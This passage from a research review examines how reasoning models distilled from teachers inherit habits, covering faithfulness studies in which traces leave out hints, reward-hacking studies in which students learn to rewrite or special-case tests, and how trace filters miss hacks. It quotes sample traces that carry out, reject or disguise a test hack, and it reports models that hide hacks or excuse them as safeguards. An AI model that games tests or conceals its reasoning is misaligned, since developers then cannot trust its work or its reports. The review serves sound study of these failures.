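Lewis-Lim and colleagues also gave their models two kinds of hint, the professor's opinion and a block of data about the question that contained an answer. The scores measure how often the trace acknowledged relying on the hint when the hint changed the answer, adjusted for changes expected by chance.

| Model | Professor: common sense | Professor: science | Data: common sense | Data: science |
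|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The students scored much higher than the instruction-tuned models on the professor's opinion, and about the same as QwQ-32B. This suggests that distillation did not teach them to conceal hints, which should have lowered their scores. Longer traces may explain some of the gap with the instruction-tuned models, because they leave more room to mention the professor. The two smaller students almost never acknowledged the data block, so a model can disclose one hint and omit another.

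In the 7B Qwen and 8B Llama students, traces that never acknowledged the hint still raised the model's confidence in the hinted answer step by step. These traces influenced the answer without mentioning the hint that had steered them toward it. The 65% result therefore shows that the students' traces affect their answers, but it cannot show that the traces are faithful.

Two studies from March 2026 cover more models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint in each of 10,276 cases where the hint changed the answer. As a check, Young rescored the traces with a keyword search, then used three other models for unclear cases. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the traces and answers separately for hint-related keywords. The table shows the three models in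 these studies that have also been used as teachers in distillation experiments.

| Teacher | Trace acknowledges hint: Claude | Trace acknowledges hint: second method | Keywords in trace but not in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 43.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |

How often the models acknowledged a hint depended on the kind of hint. Claude judged that the 12 models' traces acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about the model's own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. The keyword figures are rough, because the list includes everyday words such as "consistent" and "source", which can appear in a long trace by chance. But none of gpt-oss-120b's 819 hint-following answers contained a keyword, although most of its traces did. Anyone who distilled from its answers alone would train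 on text that leaves the hint out.

Neither study tested any of R1's Qwen or Llama students, so neither has a student's rate to compare with R1's 74.8%. The scores from Lewis-Lim and colleagues don't allow that comparison either, because that study did not test R1 and rates from different studies are hard to compare. Anthropic researchers had earlier put R1's rate at 39%. Young attributes the difference of about 36 points to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

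No study found so far gives a teacher, its student and the student's starting model the same faithfulness test. Boppana and colleagues come close, testing the updated R1 and the students but not the starting models. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare R1's 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen students with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, but leave out R1. After each step, they decode the model's internal activity to see whether the correct answer has become likely, and check whether the trace has already stated it.

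| Size | Steps that agree: Qwen2.5-Instruct | Steps that agree: R1's student |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 72.4% | 71.9% |
| 14B | 50.1% | 55.7% |
| 32B | 66.3% | 55.7% |

Distillation had no consistent effect on this measure, and most of the drop at 32B came from a single test. The kind of mismatch changed more. At 32B, the model kept writing after its internal answer had stabilised in 37.4% of mismatches, down from 57.6%, and its internal answer strongly disagreed with the trace in 28.9%, up from 7.1%. At 7B, continued writing rose slightly, from 53.0% to 57.9%. The method tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where a model settles early on a wrong one.

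A proper test of inheritance would also need a second teacher. R1 and QwQ-32B would be a useful pair, since Young found a gap of 18.5 points between them. However, the student would have to generalise, because ordinary distillation data probably contains few planted hints and therefore few direct examples of acknowledging or omitting one.

### What a copied "let me check" means

Copying itself may make reasoning unfaithful. R1's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, so it was more likely to reinforce a "wait" that led to a correction. R1 may therefore have learned to write "wait" when its internal activity marked a result as doubtful. The student is instead trained to predict "wait" where R1 wrote it, and it could do this from the surrounding text, for instance by learning that the word often follows a finished calculation. It could then write "wait" even when nothing in its own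 processing marks the result as doubtful.

R1's hesitations seem to reflect uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues counted the points where R1's traces backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation. They found 0.045 per step in ordinary traces, but only 0.020 in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90%. The link holds for whole responses, but at the level of individual steps they found no consistent relation between a hesitation and a shift in the probe's prediction.

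They did not repeat the count for the students, which would be the most important measurement for the argument. On Fan and colleagues' missing-premise questions, R1's 32B student wrote "wait" far more often when a necessary number was absent, which suggests that its hesitation at least depends on the problem. But the omission can be detected from the question's text, so the student could have responded to that without any uncertainty about its own result.

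Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, doubt that words such as "aha" report a change of mind even in the teacher. They argue that a model's "aha" changes only the text it reads when it writes the next token, whereas a person who says "aha" has just changed their mind. The probe results count against the strongest version of this view, because R1's internal activity tends to differ between traces with many changes of mind and traces with few.

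*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) describes models trained from scratch on problems, solutions and the working of a formal solver. In one experiment, the researchers paired each maze with the solver's search record for a different maze. Accuracy stayed about as high as with the correct records. A search of one maze cannot explain how a model solved another, so these models had learned to write traces that did not describe how they reached their answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) extends the experiment to school mathematics and concludes that accuracy there may be weak evidence that the reasoning is correct.

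Kambhampati and colleagues report that fine-tuning pretrained Llama and Qwen models on traces with wrong intermediate steps but correct final answers worked better than fine-tuning them on correct steps. The result is similar for models trained from scratch, although those models have no prior sense of what the words in a trace mean, while pretrained models already associate "check" with checking. The researchers also found that R1's long traces produced a more accurate student than tidier ones did, even though human readers rated R1's traces lowest for faithfulness and ease of understanding. Readers can judge only how faithful a trace looks, so these ratings are evidence about trust more than about how the model works.

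The main reply to the copying argument is that written steps affect later tokens. Once a student has written "Wait, let me check the condition", those words are part of its input, and it will most likely restate the condition next. In the pen problem, restating the condition exposed the wrong price, so a student that wrote the phrase purely by imitation, without any doubt, could still find the mistake.

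Kambhampati and colleagues can accept most of this reply. They suggest that a trace works like extra prompt text, which the model has learned to write because it makes a correct solution more likely. On that view, the words affect the answer but need not describe how the model reached it. Zhang and colleagues' interventions support the claim that the words affect the answer in models distilled from R1, but they do not test whether the words describe how those models reached it.

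The reply also holds only if the student uses what the check finds, and Zhao and colleagues show that a model can fail to do so. They altered the numbers in the earlier steps of a trace and left a correct check in place. In some cases, the model ignored the check and gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered steps. Changing the model's internal activity to make it rely on the check corrected at most about 51% of these errors. Comparing how often R1, its students and their starting models ignore a correct check would show whether distillation passes on the wording of checks more readily than the checking itself.

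## Reward hacking in copied reasoning

Suppose a developer asks a model for a Python function that returns the number of days in a month. Two tests check it: January 2026 must give 31 and February 2026 must give 28. The trace might contain a hack that the model goes on to carry out:

> The leap-year rule is fiddly, and the tests only cover January and February 2026. I'll return 31 for January and 28 for everything else.

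It might contain a hack that the model considers and rejects:

> The tests only cover January and February 2026, so returning 31 or 28 would pass. That would be wrong for April, though. I'll list all twelve months and add the leap-year rule.

Or it might present the hack as legitimate work:

> To keep the function short and fast, I'll handle January separately and use 28 as a safe default for the other months.

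The open hack and the disguised hack produce the same program, which gives April 28 days. The rejected hack leads to a correct program. All three traces end in code that passes the tests, so a developer who filters traces with those tests keeps them all. A student trained on the disguised hack learns an excuse along with the code. Even the rejected hack may teach the student to look for weaknesses in the tests, because the loss includes "returning 31 or 28 would pass" like any other text.

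Teachers' traces may well contain explicit reasoning about what the grader will reward. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason this way without special prompting.

### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a few overt hacks in a teacher's traces can make student models from other families cheat. The task is a number game in which the model must write an expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. For example, given 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, it can write 44 + 19 + 35. The model receives two Python files, one containing the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and another that checks the answer. It returns both files, so it can cheat by tampering with either.

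The experiment uses two rewards:

$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \text{ if the returned test passes}, \qquad R_{\text{true}} = 1 \text{ if the expression solves the original problem}$$

Each reward is otherwise 0. A hack is a response with $R_{\text{proxy}} = 1$ and $R_{\text{true}} = 0$. Reinforcement learning used the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting, and the true reward was used only to measure cheating.

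The team collected about 16,000 solutions from the teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, with summaries of its reasoning in place of the full traces. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but when it could not find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test so that any answer would pass. The team followed common practice and kept every response that passed the test o4-mini returned. That left 15,599 examples, of which about 1.2%, or roughly 190, were hacks.

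The team first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six improved at the game. The team then fine-tuned models on o4-mini's examples and applied the same reinforcement learning. Hacking was still close to zero after fine-tuning, but in several students it rose sharply within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The table shows five of the models that had not hacked when trained with reinforcement learning alone.

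| Student | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Did not learn to hack | 80–90% at its peak |
| Qwen3-8B | Did not learn to hack | 80–90% at its peak |
| Qwen3-4B | Did not learn to hack | Below 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Did not learn to hack | Below 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Did not learn to hack | Near zero |

In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of the problems under greedy decoding and 85% at a temperature of 1. As hacking became more common, this student and Qwen3-8B solved fewer problems legitimately. When the team removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the student solved about 78% of the problems.

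The smaller students hacked less, but size may not be the reason. The team trained all the weights of the 3B and 4B models but only low-rank adapters for the larger ones, so size and training method changed together.

The share of hacks in the data also mattered. In a further experiment, the team trained three 3B models on 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time at every share, but it reached that rate sooner when the share was higher. The 5% set contained 100 hacks. The full data contained roughly 190, yet the model hacked less than 20% of the time after training on it. A large number of honest examples apparently dilutes the effect.

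The students also cheated outside the game. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the team used GPT-5 nano to identify hacks among the solutions that passed the visible tests. Its judgments had moderate to substantial agreement with those of human annotators. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of hacks rose from 3% to 38% after distillation and reinforcement learning. One problem asked for the largest divisor of $n$ smaller than $n$. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the student wrote a function that always returned 1. In the number game it had rewritten the tests, so it had learned something broader than that one trick.

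### How a rare hack grows

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same data and found that it hacked 4.7% of the time before any reinforcement learning, about four times the share of hacks in the examples. One likely reason is that o4-mini cheated when it was stuck, and a weaker student gets stuck more often. This student solved only about 60% of the problems in a version of the game that made cheating impossible.

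Both teams used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. In the standard version, an attempt with reward $r_i$ receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem, and seven honest ones fail while one hack passes. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the hack scores +2.65 and each failure −0.38. On an easy problem where six honest attempts and the hack pass, the hack scores only +0.38, the same as each honest success. The hack therefore gains most on the problems the model cannot yet solve.

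A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can add up. Let $h$ be the share of attempts that hack, and suppose that hacks always pass and honest attempts pass with probability $a$. If the model learns in each round to reproduce the mix of attempts that passed, the new share $h'$ satisfies

$$\frac{h'}{1-h'} = \frac{1}{a} \cdot \frac{h}{1-h}$$

If hacks start at 1% of attempts, they reach half after nine rounds when honest attempts pass 60% of the time, and after 44 rounds when honest attempts pass 90% of the time. Real training steps change a model far less than these rounds do, and honest attempts improve during training, but a hack still spreads more slowly in a model that is better at the task.

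The model also has to produce the hack before training can reward it. In *Countdown-Code*, the model made eight attempts per problem, and the batch size was 32. If each step covered 32 problems, the model made 256 attempts per step. A hack with a 1% chance per attempt would appear two or three times per step. One with a one-in-a-million chance would appear about once in 3,900 steps, and the run lasted only around 600. Distillation can therefore have a large effect even if it raises the probability only from almost nothing to 1%.

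Ward and colleagues observed this selection among several rare hacks. After fine-tuning, their student in 2.0% of attempts replaced the test with one that always passes, and in 1.6% removed the check on which numbers it had used. After reinforcement learning, it used the always-passing test in most attempts. When the team penalised that hack, the student stopped using it and instead removed the check in about 26% of attempts.

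However, a model's starting rate of hacking does not determine how soon hacking takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran reinforcement learning 325 times on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, using programming problems with known loopholes. They recorded the training step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. Some models that hacked more at the start reached this point later than others that had hardly hacked. More attempts per problem made hacking take over sooner, as did moving from easy problems to hard ones. The timing also varied between runs with identical settings.

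### Why Qwen3 moved more slowly

In *Countdown-Code*, hacking rose more slowly in the Qwen3 models than in Qwen2.5. Khalifa and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen3's pretraining emphasized mathematics more. This explanation fits the calculation above, since a model that solves more problems honestly gains less from cheating.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* suggests another possibility, that Qwen3 models are slower to start hacking unprompted after they learn how. EleutherAI's researchers had struggled to make Qwen3 models hack through reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked for it. They then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 new kinds. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b each found about 35%. Without that instruction, gpt-oss-20b still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen3-32B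 fewer than 5%. EleutherAI does not say who or what wrote the examples, so the experiment is evidence of differences between the students, not of transfer from a particular teacher.

These explanations are compatible, and neither has been tested directly in the number game. Deng and colleagues' results also varied between runs, so one slower rise may not mean much.

### Hacks left out of the reasoning or excused

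In the example trace published in *Countdown-Code*, a distilled student openly describes its hack. Other models cheat without mentioning it, or describe it as a precaution. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) examines both behaviors as part of a study of how hacks spread between coding agents that work together. This spread is not distillation, because no model in the study trained on another model's hacking traces.

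The team instead produced its hacking agents in two other ways. It trained some models on synthetic documents about cheating in programming tests, then on ordinary conversations, and finally with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. For others, it skipped the first two stages and began reinforcement learning with a prompt that described the hacks. One version of the prompt included a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them, but the models still learned to hack.

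Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the reasoning before each confirmed hack admitted the hack, left it out or presented it as legitimate. Its labels matched a human annotator's in 93% of cases in a check on one model.

| Model | Documents: admitted | Left out | Excused | Warning: admitted | Left out | Excused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 69.9% | 29.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 95.3% | 3.7% |
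| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69.8% | 28.8% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 37.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 59.3% | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |

The same model could be open in one setting and secretive in the other, so the habit is not simply a trait of a model family. Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking in the number game but learned it in this setting.

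Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's excuses for the hack often described it as a way to prevent reward hacking. In multiple-choice questions, the model still identified ending the test program early as cheating. But when the question was about a step it was considering itself, it tended to call the same trick a safeguard. It already did this to some extent before reinforcement learning, and training with the warning strengthened the tendency.

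The hacks spread through prompts. Other agents, whose weights did not change, read solutions that had passed the tests and then wrote their own. After reading ten solutions from the Qwen2.5-Coder-14B model that hacked, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%.

Code comments justifying the hacks may have helped them spread. In a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that each read the previous agent's code, these comments became more common and more persuasive. Qwen3-235B hacked in 15.6% of its submissions after reading ten solutions from the original Gemma source, and in 87.1% after reading ten from the sixth agent in the chain. The later agents had also embedded the hack in more normal-looking code, so the comments may explain only part of the increase.

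These models had no hacking teacher, so a student that leaves a hack out of its trace may not have copied the omission. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom also report such omissions arising during reinforcement learning. They found that a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model left hacks out of its trace more often under a stronger penalty for drifting from its starting point. To show that students copy excuses, an experiment would have to compare students trained on excused hacks with students trained on the same hacks, openly described.

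### Training on hacks by frontier models

Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on hacks from other companies' models. The examples came from *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which contains 3,632 hacks and 2,352 honest solutions by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on multi-step programming tasks. Half of the training examples were hacks and half were honest solutions. Ward and colleagues compared the resulting student with Qwen3-32B without this training and with a student trained only on the honest half, using 99 new tasks with weaknesses in their grading.

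When the prompt asked for hacks, both the untrained model and the student trained on honest examples hacked in about 30% of tasks. A student trained on all the examples hacked in about 80%, even after the team removed half of its added weights. Without such a prompt, the differences were much smaller, and most versions of the model, including both controls, hacked in fewer than about 5% of tasks. The exceptions were the student trained on all the examples and one trained on a set that was still about 44% hacks. These results come from one training run per method.

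This is cross-family transfer with suitable controls, but the teachers cheated after the collection's creators added a prompt asking for hacks. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports that the agents' original reasoning still refers to this prompt. Ward and colleagues removed the prompt from the training examples, but the student may still have learned partly to follow requests to hack, which would fit its high hacking rate when the test prompt included such a request.

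### Copying or discovery

*Countdown-Code* tests most directly whether reinforcement learning would eventually have found the same hack without the teacher's examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to hack during reinforcement learning without distillation, or after distillation on honest examples, but it hacked almost constantly after distillation on data that included 1.2% hacks. The honest examples also came from o4-mini, so neither longer reasoning nor the teacher's general style can explain the difference. The student trained on honest examples still failed about 22% of the problems, so it had plenty to gain from hacking but did not discover how.

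The form of the hack also suggests copying. The distilled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always hacked by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without distillation, always changed the target instead. When it was asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it reached 175, suggested that the problem might contain an error, and replaced 57 with 175. The distilled model gave up on the same problem and rewrote the test to accept any answer, although 83 − 96/6 − 10 is a solution. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the contrast is only suggestive.

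Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's hacking can be explained by its discovering hacks during reinforcement learning. It hacked about 60% of problems after reinforcement learning alone. When it first trained on the 2,000 examples with 5% hacks and then went through reinforcement learning, its rate levelled off at about 19%. Distillation may even have reduced its hacking, perhaps because the honest examples taught it to solve more problems. The two figures come from different measurements, but the gap is large.

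A model that seems to discover a hack during reinforcement learning may have learned about it from pretraining text. Anthropic found that training on documents that discuss reward hacking but don't demonstrate it could raise or lower a model's rate of hacking, and that the change often persisted through later training.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct might also have found the hack unaided in a much longer run, but copying is the better explanation within the training it received. The student copied a small probability of cheating in a particular way, and reinforcement learning turned that into a habit. A developer who tested the student straight after distillation would have seen almost nothing wrong.

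## What filtering the traces removes

Before training a student, a developer can discard some of the teacher's traces. An outcome filter keeps a trace only if its final answer passes a check, such as matching a reference answer or passing a set of tests. A content filter drops a trace because of a feature of its text, such as its length, a second language or a forbidden phrase. DeepSeek used both kinds of filter to prepare the data for R1's students.

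An outcome filter that uses only the January and February tests keeps all three traces for the days-in-a-month function. A content filter that drops any trace mentioning the tests removes the open hack, but it also removes the trace that rejects the hack and ends in a correct program. It keeps the disguised hack, which never mentions the tests. Adding an April test to the outcome filter would remove both hacks and keep the correct program.

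An outcome filter is therefore only as reliable as the check it uses. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that rule-based checkers can reject a right answer written in an unexpected form, and that superficial cues can sway a model acting as judge. The table shows what each kind of filter can do about the five habits.

| Habit | Outcome filter | Content filter |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Keeps any long trace with a right answer | Measures length exactly, but not how much length the problem needed |
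| Overthinking | Drops traces that never reach an answer, keeps those that reach it and carry on | Finds loops and counts words such as "wait", but cannot easily tell a useful check from a useless one |
| Language mixing | Misses it | Finds most of it with a language detector |
| Unfaithful reasoning | Misses it | Misses most of it, but can check whether a trace mentions a hint that the developer knows about |
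| Reward hacking | Drops hacks that fail the check, keeps those that pass | Finds openly described hacks, misses many that the trace excuses or leaves out |

An outcome filter can also make a habit more common in the data. Suppose a teacher makes 100 attempts at a hard problem, of which 10 solve it, 5 pass by hacking the test and 85 fail. The filter keeps 15 traces, and a third of them are hacks, up from 5% before filtering. On an easy problem with 95 honest solutions and one hack, the share of hacks stays at about 1%.

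Filtering could also encourage overthinking. If a training question is accidentally missing a number, a trace that points this out and stops will not match the reference answer, but one that guesses the number might. The student would then learn to keep working on unanswerable questions.

### Checking the answers

The largest set of filtering experiments comes from OpenThoughts, a project that builds public training data for reasoning models and made the OpenThinker students. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues describe more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose such data. The filtering experiments used R1 as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, so the traces passed between model families.

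For each subject, R1 wrote 63,200 answers. The team filtered them and trained a student on 31,600 of those that remained. It also trained one student on a random half of the answers and another on all of them. The table gives each student's average accuracy, in percent, over eight mathematics, programming and science tests. The figures come from the 2026 version, *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues). Its mathematics results are unchanged from 2025.

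| Answers used for training | Mathematics questions | Programming questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Judged correct by a GPT model | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| In agreement with the majority | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Shortest | 41.1 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| Longest | 40.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
| Written in one language | 41.1 | 40.6 | 37.4 |
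| Without very long paragraphs | 38.0 | 30.3 | 35.9 |

No filter clearly beat training on all the answers, so Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final recipe. But the student trained on all the answers had twice as many examples as the students trained on filtered answers. Compared with training on a random half, most filters helped on programming questions, where keeping the shortest answers gained 2.2 points, but none helped on mathematics. The standard errors are about half a point.

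The best filter for programming, at 42.3%, was a small classifier trained to tell R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's. It kept the answers that looked most typical of R1. Like selecting traces for their teacher sentences, this probably concentrates the teacher's manner in the data.

These experiments measured accuracy, so we don't know from them how much filtering changes a student's habits. For example, the one-language filter lowered accuracy by half a point on mathematics questions and raised it slightly on the other two subjects, but nobody counted how often the resulting students mixed languages. Dropping answers with paragraphs of more than 750 words, a rule similar to one of DeepSeek's, lowered accuracy on programming questions by almost ten points.

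An earlier comparison used a whole data set. According to Bespoke Labs' *Scaling Up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*, the project collected R1's traces for 173,000 questions, and verification cut them to 114,000. Guha and colleagues trained students on both versions:

| Student | Without verification | With verification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 62.1% | 64.5% |

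Verification lowered the smaller student's average and raised the larger student's. The unverified set was about 50% larger, which may explain why the smaller student did better with it, though the larger student did better with less data.

Verification may add so little partly because models can still learn from wrong traces. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on a stronger model's traces with wrong final answers can improve mathematical reasoning more than training on correct solutions written by people. Many of these traces contain correct intermediate steps, and their style is closer to the student model's own than the style of the human solutions is. The wrong-answer imitations that Lippmann and Yang made with GPT-4o also raised the scores of the models trained on them.

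The choice of checker affects the result too. When the team replaced a model acting as judge with Math-Verify, a program that extracts and compares answers, only 83,000 of the 114,000 examples remained. The student trained on them scored 82.2% on MATH-500, while the student trained on the full set scored 89.0%. Math-Verify also graded these tests. When a different program read the students' answers, the scores were 55.0% and 84.4%, respectively. A checker can therefore distort both the training data and the student's measured score. The smaller data set may also explain part of the filtered student's lower score.

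Two attempts at stricter checking did not help either. The team had GPT-4o-mini write unit tests for programming examples and kept those whose Python code passed. A student trained on these examples scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.5% for one trained on an equally large random sample. Tests written by a weak model may be wrong. Removing proof questions, which have no final number to check, lowered the average score from 41.9% to 39.4%.

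An outcome filter can work without an answer key. Guha and colleagues had R1 classify each of 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions five times as conservative, liberal or neither. A student trained on the traces that agreed with the majority of the five scored 81.9%, and one trained on the traces that agreed with expert labels scored 82.8%. R1 scored 73.9%. The researchers did not train a student on the unfiltered traces, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from filtering.

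Filtering traces for correct answers does not guarantee that the student will behave well in other ways. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave responses with the worst possible rating to 14.5% of requests before training on R1's verified traces and 36.8% after. Checking the answers did not prevent this increase, but the increase is not evidence that the student copied R1, because fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals.

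### Limiting the length

Checking answers also removes some long traces. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 7,817 tokens when it solved an AIME 2024 problem and 18,198 when it failed. Harder problems explain part of that difference, but longer responses to the same problem also tend to be wrong more often. When Guha and colleagues sampled several responses to each problem, the student was right 66.7% of the time if they took the shortest and 36.7% if they took the longest. If teachers' traces follow the same pattern, an outcome filter drops many of the longest ones.

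The team also limited length directly by taking 12,000 examples from its third data set, whose traces came from QwQ-32B, and removing every trace above a certain number of tokens. QwQ-32B and the project's usual student both come from Alibaba, so this experiment is weaker evidence about transfer between companies.

| Longest trace kept | Average length | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
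| No limit | 11,593 | 34.0% | 84.0% | 45.6% |
| 8,192 tokens | 4,775 | 22.0% | 79.6% | 44.4% |
| 4,096 tokens | 2,305 | 18.3% | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1,343 | 16.7% | 70.2% | 32.3% |

Accuracy fell with every reduction in the length limit, most steeply on the competition problems. Guha and colleagues conclude that long reasoning in the training data is useful. But the limits also reduced the number of examples, and they removed hard problems more often than easy ones because hard problems need longer traces. A fairer test would keep the same questions and choose a shorter correct trace for each. Selecting the shortest answers comes closer to that test, and it lowered accuracy on mathematics questions by only half a point compared with random choice.

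In another run, the team tried to remove self-reflection by deleting phrases such as "wait" and "but wait". Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 5.0%. The procedure cut the average trace from 11,593 tokens to 328, so it must have removed nearly all of the working along with the hesitation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much the student needed the hesitation.

### Choosing another teacher

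Changing the teacher from R1 to QwQ-32B made more difference than any answer filter. The average rose from 42.3% to 44.2% on programming questions and from 41.6% to 44.2% on mathematics questions, even though R1 itself scored higher than QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. In this comparison, the R1 figure for programming is identical to the classifier's result in the filtering experiments, and the R1 figure for mathematics is identical to the random half's. An appendix to the 2026 version gives lower R1 scores, 38.0% and 40.6%, which would put QwQ-32B ahead by 6.2 and 3.6 points. QwQ-32B may also have had an advantage because it shares a developer with the student.

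The third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, often leaves out the marker that testing programs use to find where the code begins, so it scored close to zero on programming tests. A Qwen student trained on the teacher's answers to programming questions averaged 0.5% on such tests. The student probably copied the omission, although Guha and colleagues did not check this.

### Right answers written backwards

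Some traces pass an outcome filter because the teacher was given the answer in advance. In the self-taught reasoner method, a model first tries to solve each problem unaided. When it fails, the developer gives it the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. Aneesh and colleagues similarly gave Kimi K3 the product of each chemical reaction.

In the pen problem, a teacher that already has the answer, £8, could multiply four packs by £2 and stop without checking whether the discount applies. The trace would be correct and tidy, but a student that learned to work this way would get the price wrong on any order over £8.

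*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) varied only whether the teacher saw the answer while writing its traces. Students trained on traces from a teacher that had seen the answer were less accurate, even when every trace had passed verification. The standard correctness filter cannot detect the difference because both kinds of trace end in the right answer. The researchers could still predict the loss of accuracy from unlabelled samples before any fine-tuning.

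The experiment measured accuracy, not faithfulness. But a derivation written to reach a known answer is unfaithful in the sense used here, because the answer came first. A record of how the teacher produced each trace is more useful against this kind of unfaithful reasoning than a filter on the finished text, because a developer who knows which prompts contained the answer can leave out the resulting traces.

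### Honest solutions, more hacking

Even a nearly perfect outcome filter can leave behind reasoning that encourages a habit. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained a model only on honest solutions to programming problems and found that it reward hacked more than before.

Each problem came with several test cases, one of them wrong. For example, one problem asked for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 from the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as an exception, which counted as a hack. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution", it hacked 28% of the time.

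They then built a training set with no hacks in it:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten solutions to each problem.
2. A judge model identified the hacks, and the researchers selected honest solutions.
3. They inspected the remaining examples by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed.

This left 146 examples, each with its reasoning. The researchers trained two versions of GPT-4o-mini on them, one with the instruction still in the prompt and one without it, and tested both on new problems of the same kind.

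When the instruction stayed in the prompt, hacking fell, as one would expect after training on honest solutions. Without it, hacking rose well above the original model's rate, almost as much as it did after ordinary training on nothing but hacks. That comparison is uneven because the ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt. A model trained that way could learn to hack when told to without becoming more likely to hack unprompted.

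The reasoning is the likely cause. Half of the kept traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test case was wrong. The trace for the smallest-number problem identifies the error, discusses adding a condition to work around it, and then gives the correct function. An outcome filter keeps this example because the final program doesn't work around the test. But without the instruction in the prompt, the student learns to reason about working around tests when nobody has asked it to.

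The researchers judged two of ten random traces suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. A content filter that removed every trace that mentions the tests would discard half of the data, including many traces in which the mention was harmless.

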